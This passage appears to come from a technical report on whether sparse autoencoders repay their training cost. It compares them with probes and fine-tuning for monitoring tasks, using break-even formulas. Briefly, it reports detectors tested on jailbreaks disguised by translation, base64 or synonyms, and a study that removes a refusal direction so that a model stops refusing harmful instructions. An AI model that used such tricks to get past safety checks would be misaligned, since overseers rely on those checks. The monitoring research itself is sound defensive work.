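Let Δq = q_S − q_R, the SAE's gain in quality, and Δm = m_R − m_S, its saving per task. The SAE comes out ahead once K × (v·Δq + Δm) is greater than F. The break-even number is therefore

K* = F / (v·Δq + Δm)

*DecomposeRL* (2026) contains a case in which K* is less than one. A small judge model, trained once in about 24 GPU-hours, replaced a large model that scored outputs during training. This cut each later training run from 240 GPU-hours to 48, a saving of 192, so K* is 24/192, or one-eighth. Accuracy fell by half a point on the main tests and by about a point on two others, so the quality term is negative, but the saving outweighs it unless a point of accuracy is worth hundreds of GPU-hours.

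If the denominator is zero or negative, the SAE gains nothing or falls further behind with each task, so no amount of reuse makes up for F.

With the same labels, an SAE probe takes slightly more compute than a plain probe, so it can make up for the upfront training compute F only by giving better results or needing fewer labels.

A developer who trains an SAE can still use plain probes, so Δq should measure the gain from having the SAE as an additional option. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) measured this gain in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose the best of several ordinary methods and recorded its score on separate test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes added to the set of methods. The gain is the second test score minus the first. It can be negative, because a method sometimes does best on validation data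 by luck.

### The example in compute

The simplest version of the sum assumes equal quality and counts only compute. F is then 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

| Rival | Saving with the SAE (FLOPs) | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tune | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ per task | About 3,900 tasks |
| Low-rank fine-tune | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ per task | About 6,000 tasks |
| Linear probe | −1.9 × 10¹⁴ per task | Never |
| Same-sized model reading every token | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ per token | About 7 billion tokens |

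The fine-tuning rows count only training the detectors. In use, a separate fine-tuned detector also has to process every token, so with heavy traffic, it would take fewer tasks to offset the SAE's training.

The last row assumes that the monitored model has already computed the activations, so the SAE adds only an encoder pass. With a single detector, the SAE breaks even after about 7 billion tokens, which a busy product could reach. If ten separate models each read all the traffic, one SAE could replace them and break even after about 700 million tokens. But a developer who uses Tillman and Mossing's shared template needs little more than one pass over the traffic for all ten categories, which raises the break-even point back to near 7 billion.

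A linear probe takes 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs to train and, compared with the same alternative, saves that much compute after about 100,000 tokens, far sooner than the SAE does. Most of what the SAE appears to save comes from reading activations that already exist, which a probe does too.

These results all depend on the example's 8 billion training tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on only 5 to 50 million tokens scored about 0.70 to 0.77 on a test of how well a single latent detects a concept, while an SAE trained on 500 million tokens scored 0.67. If 50 million tokens were enough in the worked example, F would fall 160-fold and the SAE would overtake full fine-tuning after about 24 tasks.

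That is probably too optimistic. The SAEs in those tests had roughly 800 to 2,000 latents active on each token, far more than the few dozen in a typical TopK SAE. The paper also warns that a second training run may not find the same latents, even if the scores are good. Cheaper training would not help against a linear probe anyway, because each additional task would still cost more with the SAE.

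### The example in money

The example's GPU price of $3 an hour is realistic. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports spending about $690 for 29 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or $2.97 per GPU-hour. The example's prices for labels and staff time are still assumptions.

With staff time and descriptions included, F is $9,050. Each SAE probe saves about 6.5 cents of GPU time compared with a full fine-tune, so the SAE breaks even after about 140,000 tasks instead of 3,900. The number rises because most of the SAE's cost is staff time, and using an SAE probe saves no staff time on each task.

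Labels can change the result completely. In the example, 1,000 labels cost $250. Suppose an SAE probe reached the same quality with 100:

| Price of a label | Saving per task | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| $5, from an expert | $4,500 | Just over 2 tasks |
| 25 cents, from an annotator | $225 | About 40 tasks |
| 0.15 cents, from a language model | $1.35 | About 6,700 tasks |

The case for the SAE is therefore strongest where labels need expert knowledge and a language model can't supply them. It also depends on the SAE probe needing fewer labels, which developers have to test.

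Detection quality can matter as much as savings on labels. If catching an extra percentage point of harmful requests is worth $500 to a developer over a detector's life, an SAE that gains one point on every task breaks even after about 18 tasks. If the SAE saves $225 in labels per task but loses half a point, the developer is $25 worse off on each task and never recovers the upfront cost.

The same amount of compute can also take more GPU time, and so cost more, for some kinds of work than for others. Sardana and colleagues note that training typically uses 40% to 60% of a chip's peak speed, while generating text can use as little as 1%, because the model has to produce tokens one after another. Processing a prompt is closer to training in this respect. Assuming 2 trillion tokens of use, they compared a 70-billion-parameter model trained according to the standard scaling law with alternatives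 of equal quality. The 70-billion-parameter model needed only 1.3% more compute than the alternative that minimised compute, but it cost 36% more than the one that minimised money spent.

An SAE recovers its upfront cost sooner when the alternative is a model that writes out its reasoning. In the example, reading a billion tokens costs about $38, and the SAE takes about 250 billion tokens to recover the full $9,050 when compared with a monitor that only reads. If the monitor also writes 100 tokens about each 1,000-token conversation, and each written token costs 50 times as much as a token it reads, the monitor costs six times as much per conversation. The SAE then breaks even after about 40 billion tokens. A linear probe would still be cheaper than either.

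### Giving the probe an equal budget

Another fair comparison is to give both methods the same compute budget and see which does better. Cutting the SAE's budget to the probe's 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs makes no sense here, because that would train the SAE on about 124,000 tokens, fewer than the number of latents in its dictionary.

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) criticises a similar comparison between language models. To match compute, its designers shrank BERT, a standard baseline, to 20 million parameters and 6 layers, while the new model had 425 million parameters and 40 layers. Dehghani and colleagues argue that this left the baseline too small to compete.

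Matching upwards has the opposite problem, because a linear probe has few ways to use the extra compute. The probe in the example has only 3,584 weights, and fitting them by logistic regression has a single best solution, so longer training soon stops helping. The SAE's compute would let the developer run the language model on about 65 million labelled texts. At 25 cents a label, those texts would cost $16 million, so matching the compute would give the two methods very different budgets in money.

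An equal budget in money is easier to use. For $9,050, a developer could buy about 36,000 more labels from annotators, build eight more complete probes, or search more widely for a good detector. Kantamneni and colleagues tried five types of classifier as baselines, with ten settings each, and later added a probe that learns which tokens in a passage to attend to. Adding that probe more than halved the share of datasets on which SAE probes won.

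A larger language model might supply better activations, but the developer would then have to run it on all the traffic. Spending that money on a dedicated detector may work better. Tillman and Mossing report anecdotally that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods on the moderation tasks.

Their recommendations also depend on which resource is scarce. If inference compute is plentiful, they suggest asking the model directly or, with enough labels, prompting it and then probing its activations. They recommend SAE probes when labels are plentiful, inference compute is scarce and the developer has the resources to train an SAE. If the developer lacks those resources too, they recommend a plain probe. They trained their own SAE on 136 billion tokens of ordinary text and 7.7 billion of chat, about 18 times as many as in the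 worked example.

Dodge and colleagues doubt that there is any simple way to make a comparison fair. Two methods can need different numbers of trials, and years of experience with a popular method may have already narrowed the range of settings worth trying. They suggest showing how performance changes with the budget. A researcher runs many random trials, records each validation score and calculates the best score to expect from n trials:

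E[best of n] = Σ v × (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ)

Here V is the score of one random trial, the sum runs over the scores v that occurred, and the probabilities are the observed shares of trials. In one of their tests, logistic regression was better than a neural network for budgets under 10 trials, and the network was better for larger ones. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that this estimate is biased and derived an unbiased replacement, so researchers should use the newer formula.

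Dodge and colleagues also explain that if the method with the smaller budget wins, giving it more would not change the result, but if the method with the larger budget wins, the reason could be the method, the budget or both. A probe's win over an SAE on quality is therefore convincing without extra budget, while an SAE's win needs a further test in which the probe gets more labels or a wider search.

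The comparison is harder to interpret when two methods perform almost equally well. Dehghani and colleagues reject the claim that a method is better because it performs almost as well as another at a far lower training cost. The other method's developers may not have tried to reduce its training cost, and might achieve a similar reduction if they did. The small training sets in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* suggest that this could be true of SAEs.

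### The cost of choosing from a suite

A user who downloads a suite of SAEs doesn't have to train them, but still has to choose one. Gemma Scope has about 630 SAEs of the example's size for Gemma 2 9B. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives running times on two GPUs for SAEBench, a standard set of tests. For each small SAE on Gemma 2 9B, the probing test took about 30 minutes, and all six tests together took about 138 minutes.

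At $3 per GPU-hour, the probing test costs about $3 per SAE. Comparing five sparsity levels at one layer would cost about $15. Testing all 630 SAEs would cost about $1,900, or more if the larger SAEs run slower than the small ones. The $1,900 is more than seven times the GPU cost of training one SAE. This search belongs in the upfront cost if the chosen SAE also works for later tasks. If every task needs a new search, the search is part of the per-task cost and makes the denominator of K* smaller.

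Searching a suite for the best SAE can also inflate the measured accuracy. Suppose every SAE in the suite gives a detector with a true accuracy of 90%. On 1,000 test examples, chance moves the measured accuracy by about one percentage point in either direction. If the errors are independent, the best of five SAEs will appear about 1.1 points better than it is, and the best of 630 about 3 points better. The errors on a shared test set overlap, so the real inflation would be smaller. A plain probe with one setting avoids this inflation because there is nothing to select from.

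Kantamneni and colleagues warn that picking the best of many SAEs by test score could make SAEs seem to beat the baselines when they do not. The remedy is to choose the SAE on validation data and use the test data once. But in their own preliminary search, they compared the Gemma Scope SAEs by average test score across all the datasets, found that SAEs with more active latents did better, and used that finding to choose SAEs for the main experiments. Any resulting bias would have favoured the SAEs, so it can't explain why they did worse than the baselines.

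### What a paper should report

Schwartz and colleagues propose that papers report the cost of finding, training and running a model. They estimate that the cost of a result is proportional to E × D × H, where E is the cost of processing one example, D is the number of training examples and H is the number of experiments. For SAEs, H is the easiest factor to leave out, because researchers may have trained many SAEs and published only one.

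Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that only 14% reported running times, 10% reported the number of settings tried, and none reported everything on their checklist. A later review, also called *Green AI* (2025), finds that researchers still disagree about which stages and which measures of cost to include.

Missing figures can make a break-even point uncertain. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a way to reduce the cost of judging latents in SAEs for Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. A language model judges only the stable latents, those that reappear when researchers retrain the SAE, which cuts the cost of judging from $28.76 to $2.94. But finding the stable latents takes extra training runs, and two of these would probably cost more than judging all 141 latents. The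 researchers had not recorded their training compute, so they could only estimate the break-even point.

Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting every available measure of cost, because different measures can rank methods differently. Parameter counts are especially misleading for SAEs. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) notes that the largest SAEs for Gemma 2 2B have almost 5 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the language model. A detector that uses a single JumpReLU latent needs only a few thousand of those parameters.

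FLOP counts can also differ greatly from measured GPU time. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports 7.9 hours on one A800 GPU to train an SAE on about 100 million tokens from a model with 1 billion parameters. Scaling down the worked example by tokens and model size gives an estimate of less than ten minutes. A slower chip and an additional backward pass through the language model explain some of the difference, but papers should still report measured GPU-hours alongside FLOPs.

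A paper that compares an SAE with a task-specific method should therefore report:

- whether the authors trained the SAE or downloaded it, and which decision the comparison should inform;
- the FLOPs, GPU-hours and staff time for collecting activations, training SAEs and describing latents, including runs the authors discarded;
- the labels, compute and staff time that each method needs for a new task, and its running cost per token;
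- how many SAEs, layers and sets of latents the authors tried, which data they used to choose among them, and how hard they searched for a good baseline;
- how the quality of both methods changes with the number of labels and the size of the search;
- K* for several plausible values of F and v, with "never" wherever the denominator is zero or negative.

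## How many tasks can one sparse autoencoder serve?

If an SAE has a break-even number of 40, its owner needs at least 40 suitable tasks for it while it still works. An SAE reads the activations of one layer of one model, and its dictionary mostly holds concepts that were common in its training text. If a company has r suitable tasks a year and the SAE stays useful for T years, the SAE serves K = r × T tasks. Replacing the model ends T unless the company adapts the SAE to the new one. Each adaptation has a cost A, which joins the upfront cost:

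K* = (F + A₁ + A₂ + …) / (v·Δq + Δm)

Tasks that depend on another layer, or on a kind of text the SAE rarely saw, either lower r or require another SAE.

### When the model gets further training

Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model by training it further. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether an SAE trained on the base model still works on the chat model. They replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. In the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base model's SAE did almost as well as one trained on the chat model, though it used more latents per token. Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave similar results. Transfer failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose weights differed unusually much between the two versions.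 The tests also excluded activations of extreme size, which the transferred SAEs reconstructed badly. These made up less than 1% of activations and occurred mostly at the first token of a text.

A little extra training fixed the problem with extreme activations. The team trained the Mistral base SAE on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations, after which it matched an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, with fewer active latents. This was the team's first attempt, with untuned settings, and it used 160 times less data. At the same ratio, adapting the SAE in the worked example would cost about $1.60 in GPU time instead of $250. The team did not check whether the adapted latents were as easy to interpret.

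SAEs have also kept working after other changes to the model. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applies Google DeepMind's SAEs to Gemma models after deleting some of their weights. For Gemma 3 1B, the SAE left 1.1% of the variance in the activations unexplained before pruning, 2.4% after a careful method removed half the weights, and 7.7% after a cruder method removed the same share. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several passes. SAEs trained on a base model still worked on its instruction-tuned version, except at the deepest layer.

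All these tests mainly measure reconstruction, but a detector may depend on a single latent. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two small models for five generations, each time on text written by the previous generation. They compared each generation with a control trained on the same amount of real text. The original SAE fitted the models trained on synthetic text progressively worse than it fitted the controls. Fine-tuning the SAE at each generation closed most of the gap in reconstruction. On Pythia-160M, classifiers that used all the latents also recovered, but those that used only the best one, two or five latents stayed worse than in the control. Results on Gemma 2 2B varied by layer.

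A simplified autoencoder shows how this can happen. Suppose it has no σ, and the columns of its decoder D are perpendicular and of length one. Rotating those columns within the space they span gives a new decoder D′ = DQ, where QQᵀ = I. The reconstruction stays the same, because

D′D′ᵀ = DQQᵀDᵀ = DDᵀ

but the latents change from z to Qᵀz. A concept that used to activate one latent may now be spread over dozens. A classifier on all the latents can undo the rotation when somebody refits it, but a detector built on one latent can't.

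Gupte and colleagues used a harsh test, in which Pythia's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real text, was 2.13 times that of the control by the fifth generation. An ordinary update should do less damage. Still, a developer who adapts an SAE should retest every single-latent detector and include the time this takes in A.

### A different model or layer

A newly trained model has its own activation space, often with a different number of dimensions, so an old SAE cannot be applied to it directly. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), Chen, Merullo and colleagues used two maps to apply a small model's SAE to a larger model of the same family. One map converts the large model's activation to the small model's space, where the SAE processes it, and the other converts the result back. Because both maps are linear apart from a constant offset,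 they can be multiplied into the SAE's weights to give an SAE for the large model.

Without further training, the transferred SAE performs poorly and can detect only directions that are preserved by the mapping into the smaller space. It is more useful as a starting point for training. On a pair of Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters, training from the transferred SAE reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% fewer FLOPs than training from scratch, including the FLOPs used to fit the maps. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps used more FLOPs than it saved. The estimate assumes that the activations of both models are already on disk. A developer without them would need fewer activations to train the SAE but would have to run both models to fit the maps.

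This saving is far smaller than the 160-fold reduction for a chat version. In the worked example, even a 50% saving would be only $125 of GPU time. Task-specific methods can also use the same maps. Chen and colleagues applied a linear probe trained on the smaller Pythia model to the larger one without retraining. Averaged over eight datasets, it was about as accurate as a probe trained directly on the larger model. Steering vectors for changing the language of a reply transferred well from Gemma 2 2B to 9B for some languages and badly for others.

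An SAE's layer also limits its reuse. Wang and colleagues steered an ordinary language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, with SAEs at six layers and scored how strongly the target concept appeared, giving less weight to fluency. The score was 0.15 at layer 23 and −0.02 at layer 27. A developer whose only SAE was at layer 27 would need another one for this task, whereas retraining a probe at a new layer takes a few seconds of GPU time.

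Some earlier work matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, but Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, think those matches probably depend on a shared random seed. The Google DeepMind team told them that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same one. Descriptions may therefore not carry over from one layer's SAE to the next when the seeds differ.

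### The training data

Changing the training text can matter more than changing the model. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B. One used 400 million tokens of web text and the other used 400 million tokens of chatbot conversations. They tested whether each SAE could represent the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions.

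The web-text SAE needed more than 32 latents to reconstruct the refusal direction as accurately as a single latent of the chat SAE. Removing that chat latent's direction from the model suppressed refusals to 100 harmful instructions slightly better than removing the refusal direction. Removing the direction of the web-text SAE's best latent was less effective. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for an SAE of this size to learn a latent for them.

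They also trained SAEs on the base model, and one trained there with chat data captured the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text. Reusing an SAE after a model update may therefore reduce its performance less than reusing it on a new kind of text. They had hoped to train an SAE once and use it for arbitrary tasks, but wrote that this "now seems much less likely". The evidence comes from one small model and one SAE per dataset, and a wider SAE trained on mixed data might cover both kinds of text.

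The obvious response is to train an SAE for each domain. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) did this for medicine, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. On medical text, the resulting SAEs explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs for the same models. They had latents for infectious mononucleosis and fractures of the femur, while the example latents from a Gemma Scope SAE included ones for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". The training text was mostly exam questions in a uniform layout, so some of the gain may come from learning that layout. The study did not compare either kind of SAE with a probe.

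A cheaper option is to adapt a general SAE. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) used a small sample of physics text to retrieve 13.9 million similar tokens from a general corpus, then trained an existing SAE further on them. The experiments took less than 12 hours on four GPUs, or under $144 at $3 per GPU-hour. The specialised SAE covered more of the rare physics terms than one trained further on general text.

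They also tested the approach on a practical problem. A classifier had to tell professors from nurses, but all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. Removing gender-related latents made it rely less on gender. They report its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession:

| Method | General SAE | Specialised SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Remove latents | 76.0% | 88.5% |
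| Remove latents, then retrain the classifier | 89.0% | 89.5% |

The specialised SAE gained 12.5 points at first, but only half a point once the small linear classifier was retrained. Muhamed and colleagues also used labelled data, in which gender and profession were balanced, to help choose which latents to remove. A classifier trained directly on balanced data reached 91.9%, so anyone with such data needs neither SAE.

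A specialised SAE therefore needs its own break-even calculation, which compares the cost A with the improvement over the general SAE on each task in the specialised domain, added up across those tasks. A company with ten medical tasks and one legal task might adapt its SAE for medicine and use a probe for the legal task.

### A second training run

A replacement SAE trained with the same model, data and settings can have a very different dictionary from the original. Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs whose training runs varied only in the random starting weights. They paired up the latents of two SAEs and called a pair shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, two SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. The overlap increased with longer training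 and decreased with larger dictionaries.

This makes retraining more work, because the latent behind an existing detector may have no counterpart in the new SAE. Somebody has to search for a suitable latent again and describe the new latents. It also means that a failed search doesn't prove that the model lacks a concept. Some latents that appeared in only one run had clear, accurate descriptions, so another run might have found the missing concept.

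In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found reasons to worry less about latents that differ between runs. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The latents that almost never reappeared tended to respond to fragments of words, capitals or punctuation, and masking them damaged the reconstruction much less than masking a quarter as many stable latents. As a group, the unstable latents also spanned much the same part of activation space in every run, so the SAEs seem to divide up the same information differently.

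Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the latents of several runs and kept the ones most likely to reappear. After brief tuning, the resulting SAE was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed activations about as well. Five runs in the worked example can share one set of activations, so they would cost about $620 in total GPU time instead of $1,250.

Training an SAE on less data saves compute but can change most of the latents it learns. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, a Gemma 2 2B SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared only 2% of its latents with one trained on 500 million, and one trained on 50 million shared 29%. This may be acceptable to a developer who only needs good average scores, but probably not to one who wants to keep using the same latents for years. The experiments also didn't save on collecting activations, because they sampled the smaller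 sets at random from the full stream.

The problem also affects research findings. Researchers draw attribution graphs to show which latents contribute to a model's answer. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.22 between graphs from SAEs trained with different seeds when it matches latents one to one, and 0.57 when it lets several latents in one SAE match one in the other. So much of the apparent disagreement comes from how each SAE divides concepts among its latents, but a finding about a specific latent may still not carry over to a new SAE.

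A linear probe fitted by logistic regression has none of this trouble, since the same data and settings give the same probe.

### A model replaced after a year

In the worked example, the SAE costs $9,050, and each new task saves $225 because it needs 100 labels instead of 1,000. With 30 new tasks a year, the company saves $6,750 on labels in the first year. If it keeps the model, it breaks even after about 16 months.

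Now suppose the company replaces the model after 12 months. If the new model is an update of the old one, the company can adapt the SAE. Assuming this takes two days of an engineer's time ($1,600), plus about $770 to retest the descriptions and a couple of dollars of GPU time, the total is about $2,400. If the new model has little in common with the old one, the company can train a new SAE with the existing code. That takes the same two days, plus $250 of GPU time and $800 for descriptions, for a total of $2,650.

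| Second year | Upfront cost over two years | Saved on labels | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model | $9,050 | $13,500 | +$4,450 |
| Replace it and adapt the SAE | $11,450 | $13,500 | +$2,050 |
| Replace it and train a new SAE with existing code | $11,700 | $13,500 | +$1,800 |
| Replace it and pay the full price again | $18,100 | $13,500 | −$4,600 |
| Replace it and give up SAEs | $9,050 | $6,750 | −$2,300 |

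Adapting costs only $250 less than training again, because GPU time is a small part of the total cost. A 160-fold reduction would save much more on a suite the size of Gemma Scope, where GPU time alone costs about $130,000.

When the model changes, the original $9,050 is a sunk cost. The company should adapt the SAE if it expects at least 11 new tasks before the next replacement, since 11 × $225 is just over $2,400. If it replaced the model every four months, it would have only ten new tasks each time, and adapting would lose money.

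The company also has to rebuild the 30 old detectors, whether they are probes or SAE probes. Fitting 30 probes takes less than three minutes of GPU time, plus perhaps a day for an engineer to check them. The company already has the labels, so the SAE saves nothing on labelling unless the labels describe the old model's own behaviour, such as whether its answers were truthful. In that case the company needs new labels for the new model, and the SAE could save $225 on that task a second time.

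### Who has reused public SAEs?

An open model has no fixed retirement date, so researchers can use its SAEs for as long as they study the model. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* still used Gemma 2 in 2026, after Google DeepMind had released SAEs for Gemma 3. Neuronpedia, a website where visitors can search the latents of public SAEs by description, makes reuse easier. Visits and downloads are a poor measure of K, though, because someone who looks up a latent out of curiosity counts the same as a developer who builds a detector with it.

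Published studies show more about how people use the SAEs. Some test them against a task-specific method. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, for example, uses Gemma 2 SAEs to detect whether the model recognises that a question is answerable. Others examine a model with them. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* uses Gemma Scope to look for what makes Gemma 2 2B refuse a request, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 to identify the latents that fine-tuning disrupts.

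| Study | Use of the SAEs | Result against a task-specific method |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Detecting harmful requests | Probes did better |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Classification on many datasets | Ordinary methods did better overall |
| Wu and colleagues | Detecting concepts and steering | Supervised methods did better; Jørgensen and Hansen dispute this |
| *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* | Recognising answerable questions | Probes did better within a domain; SAE latents transferred inconsistently to others |
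| *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* | Tracing the causes of refusal | Not a contest between methods |
| *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* | Tracking changes during fine-tuning | Not a contest between methods |
| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | Tracking changes after pruning | Not a contest between methods |

All seven count as reuse, but the first four do little or nothing to repay F because the SAE did not clearly improve the result. The other three have no score to enter in the formula. One way to value them is by the training they avoided. If each team would otherwise have spent $9,050 on its own SAE, about 15 such studies would cover the estimated GPU cost of Gemma Scope, but not its builders' time. This estimate does not apply to a study that could have used a $1,050 probe instead of an SAE.

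## Do sparse autoencoders earn back their cost in classification?

Classification is the easiest use of an SAE to put into the break-even formula, because an SAE probe and a plain probe can train on the same labels and take the same test. The per-task costs then nearly cancel, and the SAE has to repay its upfront cost through better scores alone. Most studies measure quality as AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Suppose a gain of 0.01 in AUC is worth $500 over a detector's life. With the worked example's upfront cost of $9,050, the break-even number is

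K* = 9,050 / (50,000 × Δq) ≈ 0.18 / Δq

An SAE that adds only 0.001 per task must therefore serve about 180 tasks.

None of the main studies counts the cost of training the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues downloaded theirs, and Smith and colleagues trained existing ones further. Bricken and colleagues, Tillman and Mossing, and the interpretability company Goodfire trained their own but left that cost out of their comparisons. Calculating a break-even number for any of these studies therefore requires combining its scores with the costs from the worked example.

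### A test on 113 datasets

The broadest evidence comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, who collected 113 datasets that each pose a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline made the front page, a sentence is grammatical or a piece of code is in Python. The team ran Gemma 2 9B on every text and saved the activation of the last token at layer 20. Plain probes used this activation directly. For the SAE probes, the team kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative training examples, then fitted a logistic regression to them.

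Their main test measures the Δq that the formula needs by comparing toolkits with and without SAE probes, using validation data to choose a method from each. Comparing the methods' average scores can miss this gain. Suppose plain probes score 0.95 on one task and 0.80 on another, while SAE probes score 0.85 and 0.90. Both average 0.875, so the SAE seems to add nothing. But a company with both could score 0.95 and 0.90, an average of 0.925, so the SAE adds an average of 0.05 per task. The company gets that gain only if it can tell in advance which method to use, so it has to choose based on validation data.

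With up to 1,024 training examples per dataset, an SAE probe scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. The team then tried harder conditions, where they expected a small set of meaningful latents to help.

| Condition | What the team varied | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkits with and without SAE probes | No meaningful average gain at any size |
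| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Toolkits with and without SAE probes | No meaningful average gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe and logistic regression | No meaningful average gain at any noise level |
| Shifted data | Eight datasets with translated or altered test texts | One SAE probe and logistic regression | Logistic regression did better |

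They compared single methods in the last two conditions because the validation data was corrupted or unlike the test data, and so could not be used to choose among them.

On such tasks, then, the SAE never makes up for its training cost. Some details of the test worked against SAEs. With very few examples, several methods often tied with perfect validation scores, and the team then chose an SAE probe even if another method was better. Including several SAE probes also raised the chance of picking one that had done well by luck. But logistic regression also beat SAE probes on average in direct comparisons, so the selection procedure can't explain the whole result. Results were much the same with Llama 3.1 8B in every condition the team repeated, though SAE probes did clearly better on a few datasets.

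One latent shows why shifted data caused problems. It detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 when the team translated the texts into French, because it did not activate on the French phrase. Its description mentioned living rooms and parlours, but not that the latent worked only in some languages.

Newer SAE designs may do a little better. Kantamneni and colleagues saw a slight upward trend across eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, but it was not statistically significant.

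Results from 2026 mostly agree. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), classifiers on SAE latents and on raw activations both scored 92.21 across eight text datasets, which again puts Δq at zero. The paper has a corrigendum, so its exact figures need some caution. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) uses labels to select single SAE latents and single coordinates from a standard matrix decomposition of the activations, then compares them as detectors. The coordinates did better, although the two methods had different numbers of candidates.

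Two studies outside language also favor linear classifiers over SAE latents, but they are weaker evidence because their comparisons are uneven. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.925 for a linear probe that predicts errors in a neutrino's estimated direction. No single SAE latent passed the study's checks for that task, though a probe on many latents might have done better. On a small image dataset, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.998 for a linear classifier and 0.897 for the best combination of SAE latents. F1 combines the share of real cases a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The linear classifier was scored on its own training data, and the two methods received different supervision.

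### Harmful requests and new jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues studied one task, detecting harmful requests, in more detail. They trained on four jailbreaks and tested on two others. They also changed the harmless prompts between training and testing. Only the test set included requests to put a harmful text in capitals or find synonyms for its key words.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on the new data. No single latent could fit even the training set. Probes with about 20 latents fit the training set and did almost perfectly on familiar data, but they did distinctly worse on the new data. The team had expected the opposite, because a probe with only a few latents should be less able to learn accidental patterns.

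The original Gemma Scope SAEs were never trained on the chat model's own replies. Training them further on chat conversations closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data costs more and worked about as well, so a company gains little by paying for it.

Part of the remaining gap comes from information that the SAE loses. The team fitted linear probes to the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the activation x. This lowered AUC by less than 0.003 on familiar data. On the new data, it lowered AUC by 0.048 with the original SAE and by 0.039 with the SAE after chat training. The reconstruction therefore omits some of the information that the linear probe uses to detect new kinds of harmful request.

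On this task, even a perfect SAE probe would improve on the linear probe by only about 0.001, so the SAE would need about 180 such tasks to earn back $9,050. The actual SAE probes did worse than the linear probe, so they would never earn it back.

The reason for the failure is less clear. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even an ideal SAE could perform worse than a probe that uses the whole activation. Their SAEs may also have missed concepts that better SAEs would learn. The reason matters to anyone deciding whether to fund research on better SAEs, but not to a company choosing among today's methods.

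### Using every token

The most favourable results come from classifiers that use latents from the whole text instead of only its last token. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues published preliminary results on prompts about biological weapons, which they asked readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. They took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, a method called max-pooling. If one sentence in a long prompt mentions a pathogen, max-pooling keeps the relevant latent's high value even when the last sentence is about formatting.

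With max-pooling, SAE classifiers did about as well as classifiers on raw activations, or slightly better, on the synthetic test sets. The raw-activation classifiers did slightly better on prompts written by people. The clearest gain for SAEs was on prompts translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64, where the SAE classifier scored 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier scored 0.90.

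If a gain of 0.01 is worth $500, a gain of 0.06 repays $9,050 after about three tasks. But the SAE behind that result was trained on a mix the team labels 90% biology, so it would suit few other tasks. The gain also depends on how many real prompts resemble the translated and encoded ones, because Δq was slightly negative on the human-written prompts.

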